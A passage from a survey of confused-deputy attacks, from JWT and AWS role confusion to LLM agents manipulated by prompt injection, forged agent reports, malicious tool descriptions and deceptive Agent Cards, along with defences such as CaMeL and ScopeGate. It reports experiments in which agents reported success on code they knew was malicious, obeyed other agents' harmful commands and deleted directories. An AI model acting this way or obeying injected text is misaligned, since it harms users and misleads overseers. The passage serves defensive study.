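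Barth, Caballero and Song proposed that a browser's guess about a file's type should never raise the file's privileges. If the server labels a file as a picture, the browser may treat it as a different kind of picture but not as a web page. Google adopted their principles in full for Chrome, as did the HTML 5 working group, and Microsoft adopted them in part for Internet Explorer 8.

After this repair, untrusted bytes can still affect the browser's choice, but the choices left to the attacker bring no extra privileges, as with the checked endorsement in the embargo service. The rule depends on a trustworthy label. If a server sends none, the browser has to guess, so a site that hosts uploads needs to label every file.

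### Tokens that chose their own test

After a user logs in, a web service often issues a token, a short signed message that identifies the user. The user's software sends this token with each later request. The signature is meant to stop anyone from editing the message. In the widely used JSON Web Token format, the token's header names the algorithm used to sign it, so that services can adopt new algorithms without changing the format.

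The service has to read this header before it verifies the signature, when anyone could have written the token. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2020), published by the body that sets internet standards, describes two attacks that this made possible. The format allows a token to name "none" as its algorithm, for cases where something else protects the message. When an attacker's token named "none", some libraries accepted it without checking any signature.

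The other attack exploited the difference between RSA and HMAC signatures. In RSA, the issuer signs with a private key and others check the signature with a public one, while HMAC uses the same secret key for both steps. If a service used RSA but a token named HMAC, some libraries ran the HMAC check with the key they already had, the public RSA key. Anyone could obtain that key and use it to produce a signature that passed.

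The library read the token's own header to choose which test to apply, so an attacker could write a token naming any user, including an administrator, and the service would act with that user's permissions. In the HMAC case, the cryptography was sound, but the attacker had chosen which calculation the library performed.

To fix this, the application lists the algorithms it accepts, each key works with exactly one of them, and the library enforces both rules when it checks a signature. The token's header still names an algorithm, but the library now compares that name with a trusted record instead of relying on it.

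A 2026 draft by Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, intended to replace the earlier document of the same title, reports that some software kept a list of forbidden algorithm names that included "none" but treated capital letters inconsistently, so attackers could get past the list by changing the capitalisation. The draft recommends that libraries list the algorithms they permit instead, much as Saltzer and Schroeder had advised. It also warns that when a server looks up web addresses contained in tokens, an attacker who writes such an address can make the server send requests from its own position in the network.

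### Cloud vendors with many customers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing and storage. A customer can create a *role*, a set of permissions in its account that a specified outsider may take on temporarily. Roles let a customer give a vendor access, for instance to monitor the customer's spending, without sharing secret access keys. The vendor may serve thousands of customers and have a role in each one's account.

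Each customer tells the vendor which role to use, and role names are not secret. Suppose Carol signs up with a vendor that already works for Bob, and enters the name of Bob's role as her own. The vendor's software requests that role from AWS, which grants it because Bob has authorised the vendor. Carol can then see or change Bob's resources through the vendor's service. The vendor is the deputy, and its selector is the step that looks up a role by the name a customer typed.

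NCC Group's *Demystifying AWS’ AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* (2019) says the vendor lacks a way to prove that it is acting for Bob and not for Carol. AWS provides the external ID for this purpose. The vendor assigns a different ID to each customer and includes the current customer's ID whenever it asks for a role. Bob adds a condition to his role so that it accepts only requests carrying his ID. When Carol enters the name of Bob's role, the vendor's request carries Carol's ID, so AWS refuses it.

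The external ID need not be secret, but the vendor has to assign it and attach it according to who has logged in. If Carol could enter the ID as well as the role name, she could supply both of Bob's values and they would match. For the same reason, Askarov and Myers reject programs that let an attacker control both sides of a comparison. AWS describes the ID as a way for whoever takes on a role to "assert the circumstances in which they are operating". AWS can check that the ID matches Bob's condition, but it relies on the vendor to send the right ID and on Bob to have added the condition.

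AWS's *The confused deputy problem* distinguishes this cross-account problem from a cross-service one, which involves no outside vendor. Many Amazon services call one another under their own identities. A customer who can set up one service to call another may be able to direct the call at someone else's resources, and the second service receives only a request from a trusted Amazon service.

For the cross-service case, AWS recommends that the owner of a resource add conditions, rather than use an external ID. The conditions name the account, or the specific resource, for which the calling service must be working. The calling service supplies these details itself, so the customer who set up the call cannot simply enter false ones. Under both remedies, the request must identify the party the deputy is acting for as well as the deputy itself.

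### A narrow interface in OpenSSH

OpenSSH is a program for logging in to a remote machine. Its server needs root privileges throughout a session, for example to create terminals and sign messages with the machine's private key. When the whole server ran as root, an error in almost any part of it could give an attacker control of the machine, sometimes before the attacker had logged in. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes how they divided the server in two.

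One process, with no special privileges, handles all communication with the network. Until the user logs in, it runs under an otherwise unused identity and can access only an empty directory. A second process, called the monitor, keeps root privileges and performs a short list of operations on request. The list changes as the session progresses. At first the unprivileged process can request only the numbers it needs to set up encryption and a signature that proves the machine's identity. Next it can request only a check that a user name is valid, and after that it can submit passwords or other proof of identity. If it makes a request not on the current list, the monitor shuts down.

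The monitor never gives out the private key, only signatures made with it. It also checks the password itself, so an attacker who takes over the unprivileged process and can send the monitor anything still cannot get a user's permissions by claiming that the user has logged in. After confirming the login, the monitor starts a new process with only that user's permissions.

Provos and colleagues point out that a sandbox around the whole server could not have done this. The privileges should depend on facts inside the server, such as whether anyone has logged in. A sandbox cannot detect these facts, so it has to allow everything that a logged-in user might need.

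After the division, about a third of the code, counting the outside libraries it used, ran with privileges. The change altered about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added some 3,000 new ones, with no noticeable loss of speed. If errors were spread evenly through the code, two thirds of them would no longer give an attacker extra privileges, though Provos and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is rough.

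Past flaws are better evidence. Provos and colleagues examined five, three of which could have given root access to someone who had not logged in, and the division would have contained all five. Some of these flaws were unknown when the programmers divided the program, so the division could not have been designed around them. An error in the monitor could still be serious, so Provos and colleagues recommend auditing its interface carefully.

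### How often compartment interfaces fail

The OpenSSH programmers assumed from the start that an attacker might take over the unprivileged process. When programmers divide existing software, they often put the boundary at what used to be an ordinary function call, where the code on each side was never written to defend against the other. Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, measured the consequences with a tool called ConfFuzz.

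ConfFuzz tests a possible boundary in an undivided program and treats one side as fully controlled by an attacker. As the program runs, the tool alters the data that crosses the boundary, including function arguments, return values and shared memory, and records any crash on the other side. It merges duplicates, discards cases in which the hostile side crashed itself, and looks for the smallest set of alterations that reproduces each crash.

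Lefeuvre and colleagues tried this on 25 popular applications and 36 interfaces, in 39 combinations. In 31 combinations, the boundary confined a risky component, such as a library that reads image files. In the other 8, it protected a sensitive component, such as code that holds encryption keys, from the rest of the program. The tool recorded 15,371 crashes from 629 distinct flaws, and all but three combinations had at least one flaw. More than three quarters had a flaw that let the hostile side cause a write to the victim's memory. In all 8 of the protective combinations, the hostile side could choose an address and make the victim read from it, which undermines isolating a secret.

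One case closely resembles Hardy's compiler. Researchers have repeatedly proposed isolating the encryption keys in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, so that an attacker who takes over the surrounding program cannot steal them. But an encryption function inside the protected area let its caller supply the memory addresses of both the data and the key. A hostile caller could point the function at the key itself, which the function had permission to read, and recover the key from the result. Lefeuvre and colleagues propose making the function keep its own record of where the valid keys are, which requires redesigning the interface.

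In the study, the number of functions in an interface had almost no correlation with the number of flaws, and the complexity of the data mattered much more. Apache, a web server, passes add-on modules a structure with more than 75 fields, many of which point to further structures inside the server. The module interface tested had only one function but 71 flaws. Moving the boundary from the module to the library it used reduced the number to 13.

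In all three combinations without flaws, data flowed only one way through the interfaces. The `su` command, for example, sends records to a logging library and uses nothing the library returns. A trusted component that receives bad data can pass it on. In one combination, the download tool curl forwarded altered data from an untrusted library to OpenSSL, which crashed even though the two libraries never communicated directly. The component in the middle may lack the information needed to check the data.

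Lefeuvre and colleagues recommend that programmers first copy data, so that the other side cannot change it after the check, and then check it before doing anything else with it. They also advise keeping internal structures out of the interface and enforcing the order of calls. OpenSSH's monitor already enforced such an order and used simple messages. Interface size had only a weak effect in the study, so those features may have protected the monitor more than its short list of requests did.

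Most of the boundaries were hypothetical and lacked the checks a careful programmer would add, so the 629 flaws do not give a failure rate for software already in use. Still, 16 of the 39 combinations came from published proposals for dividing software, and ConfFuzz also found a decade-old flaw, with limited impact, in a boundary that the web server Nginx already relied on. The count is also incomplete, because some tests reached only a small fraction of an interface's functions and ConfFuzz did not look for leaked data. It detects crashes, so it would also miss a well-formed request that leads the victim to use the wrong privilege while the program keeps running normally, as in implicit designation.

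Tools can help programmers divide software, but they have trouble preventing confused deputies. Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 211 research efforts and 61 widely used systems, and found that developers had mostly divided the widely used systems by hand. Fully automatic methods analyse which parts of a program depend on which data, but not what the data means, so they cannot determine whether a particular request is legitimate. Lefeuvre and colleagues conclude that the more automatic a method is, the less able it is to prevent confused deputies, unless a developer supplies the missing information, for example by marking which data is confidential and which components to trust.

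## AI agents that choose tools and sub-agents after reading untrusted text

In an agent built on a language model, the model interprets data at run time. It determines which parts of its input text to treat as instructions, then selects the tool, the arguments and, indirectly, the permissions.

### Several masters and one sequence of text

An application that runs an agent gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and some arguments. The model responds with the name of a tool and a value for each argument. The application then runs the tool with the credentials that tool needs, such as a mailbox login or a payment key, and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. The model doesn't need to see the credentials, but its choice of tool determines which ones the application uses.

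Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write a single step like this:

```
a(t) ~ f( · | p, Tr(t−1), M(t) )
```

Here f is the model and a(t) is the action it produces at step t. The model's input is the user's request, p; the record of all earlier actions and their results, Tr(t−1); and the agent's memory, M(t), which includes the developer's standing instructions. The symbol ~ means that the model samples its action, so the same input can lead to different actions on different runs. If the agent fetched a web page at step 3, the page is part of the record at step 4, and nothing in the formula separates it from the words of the user or the developer.

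Hardy's compiler acted for two parties and had no way to state whose authority it was using. An agent may act for many more, but it can state which authority it is using by naming a tool, which does roughly what Tymshare's call for switching authority did. However, the agent makes this choice after reading text from people who have no right to influence it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that it is dangerous to liken prompt injection to SQL injection, as many programmers do, because SQL injection has a complete cure. In SQL injection, an attacker types something into a web form and a database runs it as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command apart from the values that fill its blanks, so the database can treat whatever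 the attacker types only as a value.

A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the tokens so far. Suppose a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The model processes both the recruiter's request and the hidden text as earlier tokens. Developers can mark outside text as data, try to detect attacks, or train the model to give priority to instructions, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

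David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but they can only reduce the risk of confusion in a language model and limit the damage. Developers should assume that an attacker may be able to use every tool the model can call. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong component for it.

This argument suggests that prompt injection may never have a complete cure. It is about how injection works, not how often it succeeds, so it is compatible with the fall in successful attacks that better training has brought. But tests of a trained model cover only the attacks somebody tried, whereas a parameterised query also protects against input nobody has thought of yet. Anderson likewise complained that tiger teams that found no flaws had ruled out only the attacks they tried.

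The article also describes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose information it is processing. The Air Force panel wanted something similar for operating systems in 1972, and the drawback is similar too. An agent that has read a stranger's email would have only the stranger's privileges, so it could do little for its user until something outside the model gave it more.

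### Requesters who exceed their rights and strangers who steer

Writers on agents use "confused deputy" for two failures that need different fixes. In the first, the user asks for something they have no right to. In the second, the user is entitled to what they ask for, but text from someone else diverts the agent.

Siu and colleagues reserve the term for the first. They keep a set R of permitted pairs, in which (A, B) means that A may access B. An agent becomes a confused deputy when all three of these hold:

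1. (user, target) is not in R.
2. (agent, target) is in R.
3. The agent's action accesses the target.

In their example, an employee asks a company's agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does because it also performs administrative tasks, so it runs the query. This is the same problem Hardy described, except that the result is disclosure rather than damage. The agent should act with the employee's permissions. An ordinary access check can enforce this without understanding language, provided the database receives the employee's identity.

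Meta suffered a failure of this kind in spring 2026. Its AI-assisted support tool for Instagram could send password-reset links to people who had lost access to their accounts. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, a requester could supply an email address not connected to the account, and the system sent the link there. Whoever received it could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

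The attacks began around 17 April and affected 20,225 people, according to a filing in Maine that Whittaker (2026) reports in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains that the true number could be smaller, since some of the people who logged in after a reset may have been the rightful owners. Meta discovered the problem on 31 May. It disabled the tool the same day and cancelled the outstanding links.

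The attack did not require instructions hidden in a document. The system had the right to reset the password and used it for a requester who had no such right. The formal condition assumes a logged-in user, but these requesters had not proved who they were. Whittaker describes a chatbot that hackers tricked, while Meta maintains that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code. Under either explanation, the system failed to compare the address the requester supplied with the one on file, which the requester could not change. That check would have stopped the system from sending the link to a stranger, whatever anyone told the chatbot.

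Checking the requester's rights does not help with the second failure, because the user has those rights. Siu and colleagues call this failure indirect prompt injection. They define it as an agent following an instruction from a source that the system has not authenticated, such as a web page or an incoming email, when the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Following a recipe site's instruction to bake at 350°F meets only the first condition if the user asked the agent to follow the recipe. If the user asked for a summary of some emails and one of them contains an instruction to send out all the customer data, obeying it meets both conditions.

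To apply the definition exactly, a system would have to determine which inputs the model treated as instructions, where those inputs came from and whether an action serves the task. The framework assigns each of these three tasks to an ideal function that real defences can only approximate. The first is especially hard because it requires examining the inner workings of a neural network.

The definition also has a gap that matters for selectors. In another example from the same paper, a user asks an agent to order the ingredients for dinner, and the recipe page tells the agent which of the user's payment methods to use. The order serves the task, but an outsider has chosen which account to charge, which Siu and colleagues call a violation. Yet their combined formula for a secure action allows an outside source whenever the action serves the task, so it classifies the payment as secure. Under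 Rajani and colleagues' definition, the payment would be an attack, because the page's author determined what happened to an account they could not have accessed alone.

### Where a read-only task loses its limit

Larger systems divide the work. An *orchestrator* is an agent that breaks a task into parts and gives them to sub-agents, which may have their own tools and credentials. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, follow an invented request through such a system:

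1. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, a task that involves only reading.
2. The orchestrator reads the messages, and one of them contains untrusted text.
3. That text asks for something else, such as a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
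6. The payment service confirms who the caller is, but it can't determine that a stranger's email led to the call, or that the user had allowed only reading.

The limit disappears at step 4. Until then, it existed only in the meaning of the user's request, which the orchestrator had interpreted and was free to restate. The finance sub-agent received an instruction from the orchestrator, as usual, and had a credential that allowed the action. If the orchestrator could have passed on only a read permission that the sub-agent could not widen, step 5 would have failed regardless of the email's contents.

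Common permission systems make such a hand-over awkward. OAuth, the usual standard for giving one service limited access to an account on another, can express a limit such as "may read files". In its ordinary form, it does not record which task the permission is for, who may receive the results, or that the permission ends with the task. Even if every step kept a read-only limit, the attacker's email could still lead the agent to misstate an invoice in the summary.

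Surapani and colleagues see three differences between this case and the one in an operating system. First, a model makes the decision, and its behaviour depends on the wording of its input and varies from run to run. Second, the authority comes through a chain of people, companies, agents and services. Third, the hostile request arrives inside a document rather than as an explicit call. The second difference is one of degree, since cloud services already had such chains, but the first and third are newer. Hardy's confused deputy was a compiler, so he could read its code and find the line that opened the file.

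### Permission for a tool and permission for a call

Even after step 4, a check on the payment itself could have refused it because of the amount or the recipient. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined whether popular software for building agents includes such a check. (The "capability gates" of the title are lists of the tools an agent may call, not Hardy's unforgeable references.) The audit covered specific versions of the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments company. It looked for anything that compares the actual values in a model's call with a policy, and refuses by default, before the tool runs.

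By default, LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. LlamaIndex works in much the same way, and if the model names a tool that doesn't exist, it returns an error to the model without raising a security alarm. Stripe's toolkit limits the kinds of action an agent may take, and its key has limits too, but within those limits the toolkit forwards whatever amount, customer and payment reference the model supplies. Checking the form of an argument doesn't prevent misuse, because an attacker's account number is as well formed as a merchant's.

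Developers can add a check or a human approval step themselves, so the audit treats its findings as weak defaults rather than vulnerabilities in the products. It did not test any live service, and Stripe's servers may apply checks that the public code does not show.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic wrote in advance a call that a compromised model might produce to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal procedure carried it out on a mock payment system. ScopeGate, a checker Mellafe Zuvic built for the study, refused the same call because the account was not on the operator's list. ScopeGate allows a call only if the operator has listed the tool, any restricted arguments have approved values and any amounts are within a set range. For some tools, it also requires a key that prevents the same action from running twice. It refuses all other calls, including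 any that cause an error.

ScopeGate refused all 48 disguised or malformed calls in one test. In another, an attacking model was told the reason for each refusal and kept trying over 40 rounds. ScopeGate blocked all 29 of the model's unauthorised calls and none of 10 legitimate calls. ScopeGate's designer ran these tests and they were fairly small, but they exposed a fault in an earlier version, which had accepted "not a number" as a payment amount.

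The operator's lists have to come from outside the model, because text that corrupts the call can also corrupt any list the model can write or extend. Like the clock in the embargo service, even a sound list determines only which outcomes are acceptable, not who caused them. For example, ScopeGate would allow a refund within the limit to an approved customer even if an attacker's email had prompted it.

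Models vary widely in how often they attempt calls that such a checker would have to block. The audit cites a companion test that exposed 27 models to hostile text and counted their attempts at a forbidden call, with nothing real at stake. Twelve cheaper models, of the sort that companies use for heavy traffic, attempted the call in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for fifteen flagship models. The test gives no margin of error for this gap, and results varied widely within the groups. One flagship model made no attempts, while some others made many. Results also depended on the type of hostile text. Mistral Large attempted the call in 2.7% of trials when the text was crude and in 45.9% when it fitted the user's task, so a model's good score against crude attacks is a poor predictor of how it will handle better ones.

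*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about a partly different set of products. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, and inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of the three stopped a hijacked agent from making calls outside its task. They also read the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. These rules tie each access token to one server, so a thief can't use it on another, but they don't narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another, which was the failure in the invoice example. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells controls of this kind, but they acknowledge that none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system.

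### Text that decides which agent runs

The invoice example assumes that an orchestrator would act on a stranger's text. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested this on the AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT frameworks in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. Agents in these systems exchange both the content they have found and reports on their work, such as error messages. The orchestrator uses the reports to choose what happens next, so an attacker can benefit from falsifying them. In the experiments, a hostile web page or file caused the agent that read it to relay a false report, and the system responded by running the attacker's code. Triedman and colleagues call this control-flow hijacking and class it as a confused-deputy attack, since the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator through a sub-agent it trusts.

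The researchers tested five ways of coordinating the agents, with models from OpenAI and Google, and ran each variant of the attack ten times. A hostile web page led the systems to run malicious code in 45% to 64% of trials on average, depending on the method of coordination, though the paper's rates for individual models suggest higher averages for AutoGen. Where the researchers tried earlier forms of prompt injection, these succeeded in at most 1% of trials. The models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the contrast between the two kinds of attack is still instructive.

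GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when the researchers asked it to directly, but systems built on the same model ran it in 58% to 90% of trials when the request came through a web page. In one run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code. The file-browsing agent then wrote a harmful program itself, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In other runs, an agent recognised the code as malicious and noted this in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to go ahead. Each agent's safety training covered what it was asked to do, but no agent was responsible for the whole sequence.

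AutoGen has a mode that fixes the order of the agents in advance, but by the paper's averages it was about as vulnerable as the others. The page could no longer influence which agent acted next, but each agent still chose its action from text that all of them shared, and one of them could run programs.

Agents' trust in one another is a weakness even without a false report. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which one agent simply asked another to carry out a malicious command, and every model tested complied. The paper concludes that models appear to apply different rules to requests from other AI agents than to requests from people.

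A reviewing agent is a common precaution. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the reviewer fails. In their system, a Supervisor assigned the task, a Researcher gathered information, a Validator approved or rejected the action, and an Executor carried it out on a database of email records. They ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each.

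The first attack replaced the Validator with a routine that approved everything. Without further protection, every unsafe action inevitably went through. The Executor was then changed to require a signed approval for the particular task and check the action against a separate policy. The compromised Validator still approved everything, but no unsafe action reached the database.

At first the policy repeated the labels that the researchers used to grade the results, so the perfect score showed only that the Executor obeyed it. A second policy, which they wrote by hand without using the labels, gave the same result, though the same team wrote both. They then tested the two protections separately, in a single run. Against an attacker who had the signing key, signatures alone stopped no unsafe actions, while the policy alone stopped all of them. A signature shows where an approval came from,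 but only the policy checked whether the action was permitted.

The second attack placed a forged approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. Even without the extra protections, no unsafe action went through, but the forgery led the Validator to block 59% of the legitimate tasks. With the protections on, it still blocked 49%. Safin and colleagues attribute the difference to variation in the model's judgment, because the protections act only after the Validator has approved something. The attack aimed at modification but caused what Saltzer and Schroeder call denial of use. Adding another model to remove claims of prior approval reduced the share of legitimate tasks blocked to 7%. The Validator then approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, up from none, but the Executor's checks stopped them.

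An attacker doesn't need to forge an approval if the orchestrator already trusts the wrong agent. When an orchestrator chooses a sub-agent, it also determines what permissions that sub-agent receives, and it often chooses based on a label that gives the model's name, maker or quality tier. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called TrustFork to measure how much these labels matter, using much newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. Each of its 1,890 tasks offers the orchestrator four sub-agents, one of which has a harmful goal. The researchers could change a sub-agent's label without changing the model behind it.

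Swapping the labels identifying which sub-agents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the harmful sub-agent's response. In one run, an outside model with the family's label received permission to run a disk-cleaning program, which deleted every cache directory. The real family member only inspected the program, and another sub-agent checked the work after the deletion.

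When another sub-agent contradicted the harmful one, the orchestrator still acted on the harmful response in 72.0% of cases on average. This happened most often in the systems whose runs ended with the least harm, so a good outcome does not show that the orchestrator weighed the evidence. Open contradiction was uncommon, however, so the percentage applies to a small part of the test. Of 27,826 runs, the paper lists 760 in which a harmful sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction. Another language model did the scoring, and it agreed well but not perfectly with human experts on a sample of 96 runs.

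Hiding the labels helped most consistently of the three defences that Mao and colleagues tried. Asking the orchestrator to verify a response before acting on it helped only where the surrounding software returned enough evidence for the check.

### Tools and agents that describe themselves

An attacker can also publish a tool and try to get the agent to select it. An agent with access to a large library of tools commonly uses a search component to find a few candidates, from which the model picks one. Both steps rely mainly on each tool's name and description, which its publisher writes. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) studies attackers who word a name and description so that an agent prefers their tool to legitimate ones for a given task. Reviewing a tool before installing it is not enough, because some tools that connect through MCP can change their descriptions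 after the agent has approved them.

The attacker needs little knowledge of the target. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) assumes an adversary with no access to the agent, its instructions, its users' requests or the list of competing tools, and tries to write tool descriptions that look no different from honest ones. If it succeeds, a filter that searches descriptions for suspicious commands won't detect them. The agent usually can't discover the deception afterwards either, because it sees only the message the tool returns and not what else the tool did.

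These descriptions play the same role as the header of a login token, and a company can apply a similar fix by listing the tools that agents may use. It then loses the convenience of having agents find new ones themselves.

Agents from different companies now find one another in a similar way. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in April 2025, an organisation publishes an *Agent Card*, a file that describes what its agent can do and how to reach it. An orchestrator's model reads the card and decides whether to send the agent work, often without human review, so the card's text influences the orchestrator before the two agents exchange a message. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 cards, so public use of the protocol is still small.

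The protocol lets publishers sign their cards. A valid signature shows who published a card and that nobody has altered it since, but an attacker can also sign a card, and a signed card's claims may still be false. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues therefore built a checker that combines fixed rules with a language model judge. When they inserted attacks into real cards, the strongest judge caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless cards. On a separate set of invented cards, the share of attacks caught ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%, depending on which of nine models was the judge.

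The judge also has to read the attacker's text, and one of the study's ten kinds of attack targets the judge instead of the orchestrator. An attacker whose card fails the check can publish another on a new domain, which costs little.

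## Agent designs that settle privileges before untrusted text is read

Several recent designs decide what an agent may do before it reads any untrusted text, instead of judging hostile text after the agent has read it.

### Privileges that drop as the agent reads

The simplest such rule, which David C took from Willison and Bista, drops a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The rule needs no detector or any other judgment of whether a message is hostile, because only the message's author matters.

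A policy from the 1970s works in much the same way. In a 1977 report for the US Air Force, Kenneth Biba gave every program and every piece of data an integrity level, a measure of how far others can rely on it. Under his low-water-mark policy, a program may read anything, but its own level falls to that of the least reliable data it has read:

```
level(program) := min( level(program), level(data) )
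```

The program may then write only to data at or below its new level, so a text editor that has opened a downloaded file can no longer alter a system file. A program that has to read a download and update a system file must therefore do the update first, or the update will fail.

This rule forbids much ordinary work. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read the three latest emails and send them to a colleague on Slack. Once the agent has read the emails, it can no longer send messages from the user's account, even if all three are harmless.

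Costa and colleagues also measured how much a similar rule limits an agent's usefulness. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and Slack. Their basic agent, running on GPT-4o, marked its whole conversation as untrusted once any untrusted data entered it, and a policy then blocked most consequential actions. With no attacker present, the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 37.0% in the workspace, from 98.8% to 37.5% in the bank and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack. The share of travel tasks completed did not fall, because the policy allowed many travel tools to run even after the agent had read untrusted data.

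### A plan written from the request alone

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets the agent keep its privileges by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. It develops an idea that Willison had published in 2023, of dividing the work between two models. CaMeL handles a request in five steps:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short Python program to do the job.
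2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the results of tool calls in variables, which the planning model never sees.
3. Where the program needs something to understand a piece of text, it calls a second, quarantined model. This model can read untrusted data but can't call tools.
4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
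5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the arguments with a security policy, and refuses calls that break it.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, offer a convenient task to follow through these steps. A user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. The planning model might write:

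```
schedule = read_calendar("today")
text     = quarantined_model("Format as a list", schedule)
send_email(to = "john.doe@company.com", body = text)
```

Suppose an attacker has sent the user a meeting invitation whose description contains an instruction to forward private files to an outside address. The first line puts the invitation into `schedule` along with the day's other entries. On the second line, the quarantined model reads the invitation and may be completely deceived, but it can only produce text. On the third line, the interpreter checks that John may read data from this calendar before sending the email. No line opens a private file or sends email to an outsider, and the invitation cannot add one because the planning model finished writing the program before anything read the calendar.

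The label check adds more protection when the address also comes from data. If the user had asked the assistant to send the schedule to whoever organised the first meeting, the program would have to extract an address from the calendar, and the attacker could supply it. The sequence of calls would be the same as in an honest run, but the labels would show private data going to someone outside its list of permitted readers, and the policy could stop the call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also uses an altered recipient to illustrate the purpose of this check.

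CaMeL's planning model is a selector that reads only trusted input. The program with the attacker's flag had a capability check but no such selector. CaMeL protects the choice of tools much better than the content that passes through them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that the invitation could still alter the email John receives. The quarantined model might leave out a meeting or invent one, and John would have no reason to doubt a message from the user's own account.

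### What AgentDojo measures

The AgentDojo benchmark pairs its ordinary tasks with about 35 attacker goals, such as sending money or leaking a file. The attacker's instructions are in data that a tool returns. After each run, the benchmark checks whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether it did what the attacker wanted, which gives one score for usefulness and another for security.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. In later tests, other researchers also found that it stops nearly all attacks, but that it reduces task completion more. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and protected each agent with CaMeL, leaving out the policy check in step 5. Across five models, the average attack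 success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, the same protection lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Some of this loss arises because CaMeL's planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before that output exists, whereas an ordinary agent reads the output and then works out how to use it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add an exact description of every tool's results before CaMeL reached reasonable scores. Models that program better should find writing this code easier, which would explain why the strongest models lost less.

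*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL on newly generated attacks. The attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases with no defence and in 2.5% with CaMeL, the lowest rate of any defence in the comparison. But CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks, while another defence, PromptArmor, completed 90% and let through 7.5% of the attacks. Every figure in the comparison is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor. The difference in completed tasks is too large to be explained by the small sample.

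The researchers in the same study used a recent model, so none of the original AgentDojo attacks they selected worked, even on the undefended agent. GPT-5.5 likewise resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' version without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, since attackers who adapted to their targets in large trials have succeeded against every leading model tested. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so a model can learn to resist them.

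AgentDojo's scoring also has faults. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some planted instructions overwrite information the task depends on. In one case the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attack has replaced the bill's contents, so no defence could complete the task. Costa and colleagues found that the benchmark sometimes counted an attack as successful after a policy had blocked it. For CaMeL and similar designs, AgentDojo is now a better measure of the legitimate work they prevent than of their security, which depends mainly on whether the planning model is actually cut off from untrusted text.

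### Letting a little of the data into the plan

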